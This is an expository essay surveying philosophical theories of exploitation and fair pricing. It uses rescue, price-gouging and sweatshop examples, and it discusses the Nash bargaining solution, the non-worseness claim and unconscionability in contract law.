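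The rule that exploiting someone means taking most of the surplus gives a badly wrong answer when a lost hiker pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Suppose the hiker values survival at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to the seller. The hiker then gains $999,000 and the seller gains about $1,000, so the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus. Under the rule, the hiker is exploiting the seller. To divide the surplus equally, the hiker would have to pay about $500,000.

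The hiker doesn't have $1 million, and a reservation price arguably can't exceed what a person can pay. On that view, if the hiker owns only $1,000, the seller has taken the whole surplus, which fits the ordinary view of who is exploiting whom. But an equal division would still set the price at about $500, and a hiker who owned $100,000 would owe about $50,000 for the same bottle.

Both calculations go wrong because what the hiker would pay for water depends on how much they want to live or how much money they have. Half of that amount is far too much for water that costs the seller almost nothing.

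### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a more general solution in 1950. It compares how well off each party would be with and without a deal, and selects the division that makes the product of their two gains in utility as large as possible. Nash showed that only this solution satisfies four conditions:

- The parties leave no possible gain unclaimed.
- The units in which we measure each person's utility make no difference.
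- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the result.

When an extra dollar is always worth the same to both parties, the Nash solution is an equal split. If they are dividing $100, a 50–50 split gives a product of 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives 2,400. The result changes when one of them is poor and the first few dollars matter most to that person.

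Suppose a landlord and a cleaner can make $100 together if they agree on how to share it. The landlord is rich enough to value each dollar equally. The cleaner's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so doubling their money always does them the same amount of good, whether they start with $10 or $1,000. If the cleaner starts with wealth w and receives x, the Nash solution is the x that maximises

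(100 − x) × [ln(w + x) − ln(w)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(100 − x) / (w + x) = ln((w + x) / w)

This has no neat solution, but we can find x numerically.

| Cleaner's wealth before the deal | Cleaner's share | Landlord's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $49 | $51 |
| $100 | $45 | $55 |
| $10 | $34 | $66 |
| $1 | $23 | $77 |

At the Nash solution, moving one more dollar from the landlord to the cleaner would raise the cleaner's gain and lower the landlord's by the same percentage. A cleaner with only $10 gains so much from the first $34 that another dollar adds relatively little to that gain, so the cleaner gets less because they are poor.

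The effect is much larger in a rescue. Suppose the swimmer has $200,000 and the same kind of utility as the cleaner, and regards drowning as no worse than surviving with a single dollar. If the boat owner values each dollar equally and the rescue costs $50, the Nash price is about $181,500. If the swimmer thinks drowning is worse than that, the price is higher.

Brian Barry defended the Nash solution by imagining that the parties hire an arbitrator. Each would reject an arbitrator who seemed likely to give them less than they could get by bargaining directly, so both would accept only an arbitrator whose decisions came close to the Nash solution. This may be a good account of what self-interested bargainers would agree to, but it doesn't show that the result is fair, since a boat owner who can get $181,500 by bargaining will reject an arbitrator who would award $50.

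The solution also ignores how the parties came to be in their positions. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, burglars have left a traveller with nothing valuable except a phone. With more time the traveller could sell it for $1,000, but the only buyer around will pay at most $200, and the traveller is desperate enough to accept $100. If both value each dollar equally, the Nash price is $150. The buyer benefits because the burglary has lowered the price.

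### The price in a competitive market

In *Venditio* (1661), John Locke held that the just price of something is its market price at the place of sale, so one buyer's desperation does not justify charging more. If anchors usually sell for £100, a merchant may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 just because the captain will have to pay it. Thomas Aquinas had apparently also equated the just price with the usual market price, and he had condemned sellers who used a temporary monopoly to charge more.

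Locke's rule requires an actual market, and there usually isn't one at sea. Wertheimer therefore asked what price an informed buyer and seller would agree on in a competitive market if neither was under special pressure. If several boats were near the swimmer, their owners would undercut one another until the price fell to about $50. *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), an economic study of the law of rescue, also models a competitive market in rescues.

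To judge whether a rescuer's price is fair, Wertheimer's method requires us to decide which competitive market is the right comparison. Someone who was out fishing anyway can rescue a swimmer for $50. A professional crew that waits all month for a single call would go bankrupt at that price, so the competitive price among professional rescuers might be thousands of dollars.

The market-price rule also works better when only one person is desperate. Locke compared two ships carrying corn, one to Ostend, where conditions are normal, and one to Dunkirk, which is close to famine. He allowed the merchant to charge much more in Dunkirk, provided people there could afford it. If merchants had to charge less, he argued, speculators would buy the corn cheaply and resell it, and merchants who could not make up their losses elsewhere would stop trading. These are good reasons to let prices rise, but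 the rule then protects a captain in distress but not a hungry town, because a whole town's hunger raises the market price.

It can be hard to tell the two situations apart, and a customer can't do so from the price alone. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, which Wertheimer wrote with Matt Zwolinski, a shop raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after an unexpected blizzard. The new price may be above the competitive price if this is the only shop people can reach, but it may be the competitive price if every shop in town is running out.

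Wertheimer's requirement that the parties be informed and free from pressure raises other problems. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but the seller need not charge them as if they had already eaten. People who have spent years acquiring useful information may reasonably charge for it. In *Are we all exploiters?* (2020), Ferguson suggests that Wertheimer's idea is most plausible if the fair price is what people would pay in a *just* market. Finding that price, however, requires a theory of justice.

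In a review of theories of exploitation, Nicholas Vrousalis (2017) gives examples to show that charging more than the competitive price is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploitation. Senegal would not exploit Canadian tourists by using tariffs to keep its prices above competitive levels. But he thinks men would exploit women in a society with very many women and few men if a perfectly competitive market left the women working long hours raising children while the men worked little for high salaries.

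The childcare example is the stronger objection. Wertheimer could reply that he claimed only that a competitive price may be non-exploitative, and allowed that it might still be unjust. But a worker whose wage is tiny because millions of others are equally poor would probably care little about that distinction.

### Basic needs and past injustice

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder base fairness on what people need. They argue that we should respond to someone's unmet basic needs by helping, and that an exploiter treats them as a chance to profit. On this view, the terms are fair only if the weaker party gets enough to live on. If basic needs cost $40 a day, for instance, an eight-hour job must pay at least $5 an hour.

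This is a sensible rule for full-time jobs, but it is hard to apply to other bargains. Someone who buys an apple from a stall does not owe the stallholder a day's living costs. How much each apple should contribute to those costs depends on how many the stallholder sells, which depends on the market and how hard the stallholder works. Two very poor people can also trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs. And a rich person can pay another rich person an unfairly low price for a yacht.

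A swimmer with a good job could lose $200,000 and still have enough to eat, so the needs standard doesn't explain what is wrong with the boat owner's price either. The standard is more useful for deciding which unfair bargains matter most. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that exploitation is worst when it leaves people unable to meet their needs.

On Hillel Steiner's account, one person exploits another when an earlier injustice lets the first gain more from a deal, and makes the second gain less, than they would have otherwise. The unfair gain is the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been without the injustice. Suppose a worker earns $2 an hour but would have earned $6 if nobody had unjustly kept them out of other jobs. The employer then gains $4 an hour unfairly, even if someone else committed the injustice. But if no injustice explains the $2 wage, the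 employer does not exploit the worker, however little $2 will buy.

Steiner's *Exploitation takes time* contrasts this with robbery. A robber takes something the victim owns, so the loss is easy to see. The exploited worker never owned the extra $4, and we can identify it only by working out what would have happened without the injustice.

Rescue is the hardest case for Steiner because there may have been no earlier injustice. Zwolinski imagines a traveller who gets stranded in the desert through poor planning, and a rescuer who demands the traveller's entire net worth. This looks like exploitation even though nobody wronged the traveller before the rescuer arrived.

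A defender of Steiner could say that justice requires us to rescue people however they got into danger. On many accounts, including Wertheimer's, the rescuer's demand would then be coercive. Or the defender could deny that the rescuer exploits a traveller who is to blame for getting stranded. If rescuers always had to charge careless people very little, travellers might take more risks, and rescuers would bear part of the cost.

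Olsaretti separates whether someone is responsible for a choice from how much they should lose because of it. Careless travellers might reasonably have to pay for the search for them, but their carelessness is not a reason to take everything they own.

Zwolinski also argues that profiting from an injustice isn't always exploitation. If an arsonist burns down someone's home, a builder who rebuilds it at the normal price profits from the arson but does not exploit the owner. Steiner could reply that the fire did not change the price of building work, so p and p* are the same.

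A bigger problem is that finding p* requires knowing how history would have gone without injustice. Steven Walt objected that very few things people own have a history free of injustice. If he is right, most bargains would count as exploitative on Steiner's account, and we could rarely say by how much.

### Taking too much from people who cannot refuse

*A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (Valdman, 2009) argues that we have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot refuse our offers, or cannot reasonably refuse them. How they got into trouble does not matter, so the theory covers the careless traveller. It applies to the swimmer, the hiker and Locke's captain because none of them can reasonably refuse. Someone who offers too little for a yacht usually does not commit this wrong, because the owner can refuse.

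Valdman's duty seems closer to the ordinary complaint about harsh rescues than any of the other standards, but it leaves open how much is "excessive", so it is clearer about who deserves protection than about what to charge them. Vrousalis groups Valdman with Wertheimer as a defender of the idea of a fair price, and the duty does seem to need a separate account of what that price is.

*Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) examines how vulnerable someone must be before another person can wrongfully exploit them. A case from the economist John Roemer suggests that they need not be desperate. Two people each own land that gives them a decent living without working. One has much better land and offers the other a job on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would have 10 units of income without the deal, and the job produces another 100, of which the landowner keeps 90. The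 worker gains a lot from the deal and could easily have refused it, but Roemer thinks the landowner exploits them.

If Roemer is right, Valdman's theory does not cover every kind of exploitation. It could still be right about desperate people, since by definition they cannot reasonably refuse.

### Whether the wrong is domination

Vrousalis thinks all these searches for a fair price miss what is wrong with exploitation. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), he defines exploitation as using another person's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to extract a net benefit from them. The hiker is vulnerable to the water seller because the hiker needs water, can get it only from this seller, and cannot stop the seller from withholding it. Vrousalis argues that using such power to enrich oneself is disrespectful and therefore a form of domination.

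He uses "disrespectful" to mean, roughly, that people could not openly tell each other their reasons without cause for shame or guilt. The boat owner would have to say, "I asked for your life savings because you were drowning."

Vrousalis supports this view with the case of someone stuck in a pit. A passer-by could easily help but demands a million euros or a contract to work in a sweatshop. The person in the pit may have turned down cheap insurance against falling in. On one common view, an inequality is fair if it results from people's own choices, so this person's disadvantage may be fair. But the passer-by clearly exploits them. Vrousalis concludes that exploitation doesn't have to be unfair.

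Richard Arneson replies that there is nothing wrong with using someone's vulnerability unless the terms are unfair. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger but does no wrong by charging an ordinary price. Ferguson similarly argues that if the passer-by in the pit case asked for a fair price, it would be hard to see any exploitation. Ferguson adds that we can hold people responsible for falling into pits without agreeing that a rescuer may charge them any price.

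In the 2017 review, Vrousalis answers that people can benefit from another person's vulnerability without dominating them. A good surgeon has power over patients but helps them act for the sake of their health, a reason independent of that power, whereas a bully gets people to do things because of the bully's power. Vrousalis (2016) also argues, in reply to Arneson, that a theory based on fairness misses some cases and makes "exploitation" just another word for unfairness.

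The comparison with surgeons helps Vrousalis less than it seems to. A patient who pays a reasonable fee and a swimmer who hands over their life savings both pay to stay alive. If the boat owner dominates the swimmer but the surgeon doesn't dominate the patient, the most obvious difference is the price. Domination may explain why the boat owner's demand is so insulting, but we still need some idea of a fair price to tell which other demands are like it.

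Vrousalis (2019) argues that exploitation is one-sided service to others, brought about by domination, and that this service must ultimately consist of labour time, which we could measure. A swimmer who earns $25 an hour would have to work 8,000 hours, or about four years full-time, to earn the $200,000 that the boat owner asks for a few minutes' work. Unlike an equal division of the surplus, this comparison doesn't depend on how much the swimmer wants to live.

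Comparing labour time also has problems. An hour of surgery may require years of training, so an hour of the surgeon's time is not obviously equal to an hour of the patient's. A gift can transfer thousands of hours' work without exploiting anyone. Vrousalis accepts that an unequal exchange of labour isn't enough for exploitation, but *Exploitation as domination* (Vrousalis, 2022) maintains that neither unfairness nor defective consent can explain why exploitation is wrong.

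### What the exploiter believes

Ferguson agrees that exploitation is more than unfairness, but thinks the missing element is what the exploiter believes. For example, his return bus ticket to work always costs $5, but he would pay more when it is raining or he has a class to teach. If a fair price must divide the surplus in a particular way, most of his journeys are unfair, sometimes to him and sometimes to the bus company, and usually nobody knows which. If every unfair bargain were exploitative, exploitation would be everywhere, and we often couldn't say whom to blame.

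Ferguson therefore proposes that A exploits B if and only if:

- A gains unfairly from B, and
- A either believes that this gain wrongs B or is culpably unaware that it does.

He rejects stricter conditions. A need not intend to gain unfairly. A company might open a shop somewhere for strategic reasons, knowing that it will pay unfair wages there but not caring about the money it saves, and it is still to blame. Nor does A need to know that the bargain is unfair. Someone might sell an apple for $151 on a Tuesday while believing that it is unfair to charge odd-numbered prices on Tuesdays. The seller is right that the price is unfair, but for such a silly reason that the belief hardly counts as knowledge.

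Ferguson's second condition mentions wronging B, instead of unfairness, so that it covers people who accept a theory like Vrousalis's. Such a person might believe that they are dominating B, and so wronging B, but that the price is fair. If the price is in fact unfair, Ferguson wants to say that they exploit B.

Vrousalis thinks that people can exploit others without realising it. In one of his examples, a poor man has to sell an expensive coat, his only valuable possession, to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little, and the man accepts. Vrousalis says that the buyer exploits him. Ferguson's conditions imply that the buyer gains unfairly but doesn't exploit him, unless the buyer should have realised that he was poor.

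Ferguson's conditions are better for identifying whom to blame, but the poor man loses the same amount whatever the buyer believed. They also have the uncomfortable implication that a slave owner who has doubts, investigates honestly, and finds only propaganda in favour of slavery would not be exploiting the slave. Ferguson accepts this, although the unfairness and slavery's other wrongs would remain. He thinks such owners must have been extremely rare. It might be simpler to say that the owner exploits the slave but is less to blame for it.

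### Which measures can be calculated

Someone who has to judge a price, such as a court reviewing a one-sided contract or a developer setting a price ceiling for an AI agent, needs a measure based on facts they can find out. The table applies the main measures to one rescue. In this example, the rescue costs $50. The swimmer fell in by accident, has $200,000, needs $20,000 of it to live on, and values survival at $1 million.

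| Measure | Fair price | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division, by value of survival | $500,025 | How much the swimmer values living |
| Equal division, by ability to pay | $100,025 | The swimmer's wealth |
| Nash solution, with the utilities used above | About $181,500 | Both parties' utilities and wealth |
| Competitive market | About $50 | Rescuers' costs, or prices of similar rescues |
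| Basic needs | Up to $180,000 | The swimmer's wealth and living costs |
| Prior injustice | Up to $200,000 | What would have happened without any injustice |

Nobody can directly observe how much a drowning person values life, or what wages would be if history had been just. Wealth is observable in principle, but a rescuer who could see the drowning person's bank balance would also know how much to demand. To apply Ferguson's condition, we need evidence about what someone believed. Valdman's and Vrousalis's theories rely partly on observable facts, since we can often find out whether someone had another supplier, but we would still have to decide what is excessive or disrespectful.

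The competitive price is easiest to estimate when the same thing is sold elsewhere to people who can shop around. KFF Health News reported that a hospital charged $117,532.80 for 20 vials of antivenom after a rattlesnake bite, or about $5,877 a vial. Medicare, the US government's health programme for older people, pays about $2,000 a vial. Stacie Dusetzina, a professor of health policy, said this is also what hospitals pay on average. So the hospital charged nearly three times the usual price, which we can work out without knowing what the patient would have paid to survive.

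The comparison is only as reliable as the price we compare with. Dusetzina called hospital charges "made-up" numbers, so the bill may not reflect what anyone paid. The $2,000 price may also be too high if the manufacturers face little competition. Market prices are also a poor guide when a whole population is desperate, as in Locke's Dunkirk example. For wages, at least, we can then compare the pay with the local cost of food and housing, which we can also look up.

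## Whether a harsh offer can be worse than no offer

However we measure fairness, a buyer who pays an unfair price may still gain a great deal from the purchase. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the seller acts wrongly. If the seller had made no offer, the buyer would have been worse off, and most people would not have blamed the seller.

Wertheimer called the thought behind this problem the "nonworseness claim". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than not dealing with them, as long as:

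- the stronger party has a right not to deal at all,
- the deal leaves both parties better off than no deal,
- both parties consent, and
- the deal harms nobody else.

Wertheimer did not accept the claim himself, and most philosophers who write about exploitation are also sceptical of it. They disagree about where it goes wrong.

### The generator seller

Suppose a storm cuts off a town's electricity, and a trader brings in a generator from an undamaged city. The generator, the fuel and a reasonable payment for his day's work come to $800. He asks for $2,000. A resident who would have paid up to $3,000 accepts, so the trader gains $1,200 and the resident gains $1,000. If he had charged $1,000, he would have gained $200 and the resident $2,000.

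Many people would say that the trader does something wrong by charging $2,000. Brian Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, sets out the reasoning that leads to the opposite conclusion. Applied to the trader, it runs as follows:

1. The trader may stay at home.
2. Selling for $2,000 is better for both parties than his staying at home, both consent, and the sale harms nobody else.
3. By the non-worseness claim, selling for $2,000 is therefore not morally worse than staying at home.
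4. An act that is no worse than a permissible act is itself permissible.
5. The trader may therefore sell for $2,000.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. The non-worseness claim only compares two acts and doesn't establish whether either is permissible. An essay in Noema points out that someone can accept the claim and still believe that sweatshops wrongfully exploit workers who consent and benefit. But they must then give up the belief that the owners were free not to hire those workers.

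### Whether the trader may stay at home

We can avoid the conclusion by denying the first step. Accepting the claim then means thinking worse of people who stay at home, rather than better of people who charge high prices.

This is a plausible answer for rescues. In one of Berkey's cases, a man has a single dose of a drug that cost him $10, and a patient will die without it. He sells it to her for 90% of her future earnings. He had a duty to supply the drug at a reasonable price, so he was not free to keep it, and the non-worseness claim doesn't apply. The same is true of the boat owner if he owes the swimmer a rescue.

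Whether the trader is free to refuse may also depend on when we ask. He may have had every right to stay in the city, but if he reaches the town with the only spare generator and meets someone whose breathing machine has stopped, driving away would be much like sailing away from a drowning swimmer. We should therefore ask whether he is free to refuse at the time he makes his offer. A duty to help might discourage traders from coming at all, which is a good reason to let them charge enough to make the trip worthwhile, but it does not justify charging whatever a dying person will pay.

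Even where there is a duty to help, a harsh offer may not be worse than no offer. Ferguson considers a passer-by who demands an exploitative price to get someone out of a pit. He thinks leaving the person there to die is plausibly worse. The demand is wrong, but the passer-by at least does not carry out the threat to leave the person in the pit.

Joe Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, asks whether we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. Daniel Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, explains Horton's main example and his answer. In the example, Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. Bob would rather do this than go blind.

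Horton thinks it would be wrong to make this deal and wrong to keep your money. Bob's work is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could give him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm if you can do so without making yourself or anyone else worse off and without violating any moral constraint. But if you are going to do one of these wrong things, you ought to exploit Bob rather than leave him to go blind.

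The trader's break-even price is $800, including payment for his day. If residents face serious harm, Horton's principle requires him to go, along with everyone else who has a truck and could sell at cost. This is demanding, but less than it first seems, because few people could be sure of covering their costs.

Muñoz objects that a break-even deal may not be available. Suppose contract law or market conditions allow you only to keep the $1,000, give it to Bob, or offer him the sweatshop job on its original terms. Giving him the money would cost you $1,000, so Horton's principle doesn't require it, and keeping the money seems permissible again. Yet the sweatshop offer still looks like exploitation. Horton could reply that the offer is acceptable when no break-even deal exists, but you would still be profiting from Bob's desperation in the same way.

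Muñoz also gives the real example of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, many of whom work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave if they quit and cannot find another employer within two weeks. He doubts that the government has a break-even alternative, partly because it probably has little idea which terms would leave it no worse off. This example is weaker than the invented one, because a break-even point may exist even if the government doesn't know where it is.

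### Dealing fairly or not at all

Many philosophers say the duty to be fair is conditional. Nobody has to make a promise, but anyone who makes one must keep it. Similarly, the trader doesn't have to sell generators, but if he does, he must charge a fair price. This fits the ordinary view that he may stay at home but may not charge $2,000. To defend it, we have to reject either the non-worseness claim or the step from "no worse than a permissible act" to "permissible".

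Ferguson proposes replacing the non-worseness claim with a weaker one. If two people could make various deals that would benefit them both, at least one of those deals must be better than no deal, but the others need not be. We can then rank selling for $1,000 above staying at home, and staying at home above selling for $2,000. On this view, a harsh offer can be worse than no offer because the trader could have charged a fair price and chose not to.

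Oddly, the ranking depends on what else the trader could have done. Suppose his employer lets him sell only at $2,000. The weaker claim then implies that selling at this price is better than staying at home, though the resident pays as much as before. That seems right for an employee with no control over prices. But a trader could also arrange in advance to be unable to lower the price. We might blame him for doing so, but for the resident the sale is $1,000 better than nothing in every version of the case.

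Muñoz rejects the other step. Adam Bailey (2011), in *The Nonworseness Claim and the Moral Permissibility of Better-Than-Permissible Acts*, had already used the name "better-than-permissible" for acts that leave someone better off than a permissible alternative would. Some philosophers infer that these acts must be permissible too. Muñoz uses another of Horton's cases as a counterexample. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one of them by holding open a small escape route, or both by holding open a larger one, but either way the building will crush your arms. You may save neither, because saving them would mean losing your arms. But it is wrong to lose your arms saving only one child when you could save both, even though saving one is no worse than saving none.

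Muñoz explains this by distinguishing reasons from prerogatives. A moral reason counts in favour of an act, while a prerogative only makes the act easier to justify, for example because it spares you great harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reasons have a strength of 20 for saving both children, 10 for saving one and 0 for saving neither, and that your prerogative to keep your arms has a strength of 25.

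| Option | Reasons | Prerogative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save both children | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Save one child | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Save neither | 0 | 25 | 25 |

You may save neither child, because 25 is more than the 20 in favour of saving both. Saving one is wrong because its total is only 10, yet there is more reason to save one than none. So an act can be wrong even though it is better than another act you are allowed to do.

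This explanation contradicts the principle that permissible acts are always morally better than impermissible ones. Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler argued that the principle is common sense and has strong theoretical support, but appears to conflict with other common moral beliefs. In *Better but Wrong* (2025), David Faraci replies that some of these conflicts arise only if we make further theoretical assumptions.

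Muñoz's explanation shows that we can consistently say that the trader may stay at home but may not charge $2,000. It doesn't show that charging $2,000 is wrong. Saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from you, whereas lowering the price to $1,000 costs the trader $1,000. If people have a prerogative to avoid sacrifices, the trader could appeal to it too. Muñoz recognises this problem and concludes that we still need an explanation of why nobody has a prerogative to get rich by exploiting others.

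### Accepting the conclusion

Matt Zwolinski accepts the non-worseness claim. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (2009), he argues that the claim supports the view that charging very high prices in an emergency is morally permissible, even if it does not show that people who do so are virtuous. We can think the trader greedy and still admit that he has done more for the town than the people who stayed at home.

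This view has to explain why so many people object to such prices. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler surveyed Canadians by telephone to learn which prices and wages people consider unfair. In their best-known question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who answered, 82% called this unfair. Respondents were much more willing to accept price rises that passed on a higher wholesale cost.

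The survey shows that people object to a seller who profits from a sudden need, even when the amount is only $5 and nobody's life is at stake, but not that they reject the non-worseness claim. The store was going to open that morning anyway, so respondents probably compared the $20 shovel with a $15 shovel rather than with no shovel. To find out whether people reject the claim, the researchers would have had to ask whether raising the price was worse than closing the store.

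A discussion question in *Price Gouging, Ethics, Markets, and the Corrupting Influence of Econ 101* compares a store that raises its shovel price from $15 to $20 in a storm with a second store that charges the same price in all weather. In equilibrium, the second store stocks fewer shovels and charges between $15 and $20. Its customers never face a sudden rise, but they pay more on ordinary days, and the store may run out sooner in a storm. Someone who condemns only the first store may care more about when the price rises than about how well each store serves its customers.

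Jeremy Snyder (2009), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging*, makes a different objection to Zwolinski. Snyder agrees that supplying essential goods efficiently is important, but only as a means to giving everyone fair access to enough for a minimally flourishing life. If a generator costs $2,000, one household may buy it to keep a freezer running while a poorer household cannot afford one for medical equipment. Zwolinski replies that we have to compare market prices with a realistic alternative, and thinks Snyder's proposed alternatives would be less just.

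Snyder's objection concerns people who never get to buy anything. Berkey gives them a more direct complaint. In a second version of the drug case, ten people need the drug to survive, but the seller has only one dose. All ten beg to buy it for 90% of their future income. He sells it to one, and the other nine die. According to most theories, the seller exploits only the buyer, so only the buyer can complain of exploitation. Berkey thinks the other nine have at least as strong a complaint, since each of them would gladly have changed places with the buyer.

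Someone might reply that the seller wronged all ten by making the offer, but exploited only the person who accepted it. Berkey answers that the seller owed each of them the same duty, to supply one of them at a reasonable price. That is a good answer in this case, but it depends on the seller's duty to supply the drug. It gives less reason to think that a trader who was free to stay at home wrongs the residents he doesn't sell to.

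### Whether consent waives the complaint

Ferguson argues that valid consent removes the wrong of unfair terms. If the resident's consent is valid, this argument would also show that the trader does nothing wrong, and it does not rely on the non-worseness claim.

Ferguson points out that we already let consent do this in cases that seem more serious. Adults can validly agree to buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse off, while an unfair but mutually beneficial deal leaves them better off. He extends the reasoning of his smartwatch example to work, since people may also give away their labour.

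One reply is that a gift differs from a bad bargain. Someone who sells a watch cheaply to a neighbour as a favour would refuse more money, whereas an underpaid worker would gladly take it. Ferguson answers that this difference exists only in the mind of the person accepting the low price. The other party may be unable to detect it, so whether they did wrong would be a matter of luck. This is a fair point about neighbours, but it has little force in the generator case, because the trader knows that the resident does not intend to give him a gift.

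Ferguson also considers whether people can waive the right to fair terms. Some philosophers think that a right is the power to demand or waive something, so a right that cannot be waived makes no sense to them. Others think that rights protect our interests, and they can point to the minimum wage, which workers cannot agree to give up. Ferguson replies that having no job is even worse for a worker's interests than having an underpaid one. If those interests justified a right to fair pay, they should also justify a right to be hired, and hardly anyone believes that employers must hire everyone who would benefit.

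This reply leaves out one way an unwaivable right can help. If residents could not validly agree to pay more than $1,200 for a generator, the trader would still make $400 by selling at that price, so he would probably lower his price to $1,200. Being able to agree to $2,000 would then cost the resident $800. A person may therefore benefit from being unable to accept unfair terms, even if they would rather accept those terms than get nothing. But this is true only if the other party is still willing to deal.

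Like the owner of the smartwatch, the weaker party in another of Ferguson's examples isn't desperate. An academic with a good salary takes a badly paid second job to fund a photography hobby. The academic understands the terms, has time to think and can easily say no, so the employer doesn't seem to have done anything seriously wrong. When someone is desperate, Ferguson looks for fraud, pressure that interferes with their judgement, or a threat to withhold help the other party owes. Without any of these, he thinks their consent is valid and the harsh terms do not wrong them.

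### Bans and lower prices

Even if the trader acts wrongly, Wertheimer's distinction between moral weight and moral force leaves open whether the government should stop him. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends the position that a deal can be wrong even though no one should interfere with it, which he calls the "Reasonable View". He thinks the debate about sweatshops has often made this position look impossible, partly because people find the non-worseness claim so plausible.

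Allen Wood warned that preventing exploitation may condemn vulnerable people to "an even worse fate than being exploited". They were vulnerable before the exploiter arrived, and a ban doesn't change that. Wertheimer replies that a monopolist who is forbidden to charge an exorbitant price may prefer charging a reasonable one to losing the sale. He reasons the same way about employers who demand sex in return for a job.

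Both can be right, depending on the seller's costs. Suppose the law caps the price of a generator at $1,200, and the resident still values one at $3,000.

| Seller's cost | Resident's gain at $2,000 | What the seller does under the limit | Resident's gain under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $1,000 | Sells for $1,200 | $1,800 |
| $1,500, because of flooded roads | $1,000 | Stays at home | $0 |

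Lawmakers usually don't know which of these situations they are in. A limit that raises the resident's gain from $1,000 to $1,800 if the seller still comes, but reduces it to nothing if he doesn't, helps on average only if the chance that he comes is greater than 1,000/1,800, or about 56%. A total ban on selling generators after storms would never help in this example, because it would also rule out the fair sale.

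Wertheimer's reply doesn't work in a highly competitive market, where sellers have already lowered their prices almost as far as they can. Suppose there are 20 sellers with one generator each. Ten have costs of $800, ten have costs of $1,500, and the price is $1,600. Twenty residents then gain $1,400 each, or $28,000 in total. With a price limit of $1,200, the ten sellers with higher costs stay at home. The ten residents who get a generator gain $1,800 each, but the other ten get nothing, and the total gain falls to $18,000.

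The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats a story from the economist Michael Munger about North Carolina after Hurricane Fran in 1996. Police near Raleigh arrested four men for selling ice at far more than the usual $1.75 a bag. Whether arrests like these help people who need ice depends on whether other sellers respond by lowering their prices or staying away.

Another reason to interfere is that briefly stopping a sale might help buyers who know the deal is better than nothing but do not realise they could get a better one elsewhere. Wood also suggested giving vulnerable people the resources they lack, so they can refuse harsh terms. A town with its own emergency generators would not have to guess how the trader would respond to a price limit.

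### Whether the deal really helps

The non-worseness claim applies only when both sides benefit. Defenders of sweatshops often take workers' willingness to accept the jobs as evidence that they benefit. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon tested this assumption in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018). They worked with five Ethiopian firms that had more applicants than entry-level jobs, and randomly divided 947 applicants into three groups. One group received a job offer, another $300 and some business training, and a control group neither.

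The experiment compared people who received an offer with similar people who did not. After a year, the job offers had made little difference to income. The industrial jobs provided more hours than the informal work the control group found, but paid less per hour. Most people who took the jobs left within months. Serious health problems rose by about one percentage point for each month of industrial work. The people who received the money and training earned about a third more than the control group.

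These results show that we cannot assume a job benefits poor people just because they apply for it. They do not refute the non-worseness claim, which applies only to deals that benefit both sides. The offer may still have been valuable to the workers even if it did not raise their average income, because they could leave and many used the jobs as a temporary safety net while they looked for something better. Someone who sells a kidney or signs away their future earnings cannot reverse the decision so easily.

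The experiment is also better evidence about ordinary low-paid work than about extreme desperation, since the control group had other ways to earn money. Blattman, Dercon and Simon Franklin followed up with the same people and reported in 2022 that the differences between the groups had almost disappeared after five years. The harm to health appeared to have been temporary, and the extra income from the $300 was temporary too.

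## Unconscionable bargains and salvage in contract law

A price limit set in advance can keep sellers away, but a court usually reviews a harsh bargain after the buyer has the generator or the swimmer is on dry land. It can then refuse to enforce the price, or reduce it, without taking the help away. Courts in many countries do this even when nobody has made a threat. They mostly rely on the doctrine of unconscionability, though maritime courts have their own rules for rescue.

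### Procedural and substantive unconscionability

The leading American opinion on unconscionable bargains is Judge J. Skelly Wright's in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a furniture store in Washington, D.C. The store owned the goods until she had paid for them, and its printed contract spread each payment over everything she was still buying. Suppose a customer owes $10 on a bed and $90 on a stereo. A $10 payment takes only $1 off the debt for the bed, so the customer doesn't own the bed until they have also paid for the stereo. If they miss a payment, the store can take back both.

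Over about five years, Williams bought goods worth $1,800 and paid $1,400. When she owed only $164, the store sold her a stereo for $514.95, knowing that she supported herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government. She soon defaulted, and the store tried to repossess everything she had bought since December 1957. A lower appeals court strongly condemned the store but thought it had no power to help her.

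Wright held that courts do have this power if a contract was unconscionable when the parties made it. He described unconscionability as the absence of meaningful choice for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. Lawyers now call the first element procedural unconscionability and the second substantive unconscionability. The procedural element concerns how the parties reached their agreement, for example whether one had far less bargaining power or the other hid important terms in fine print.

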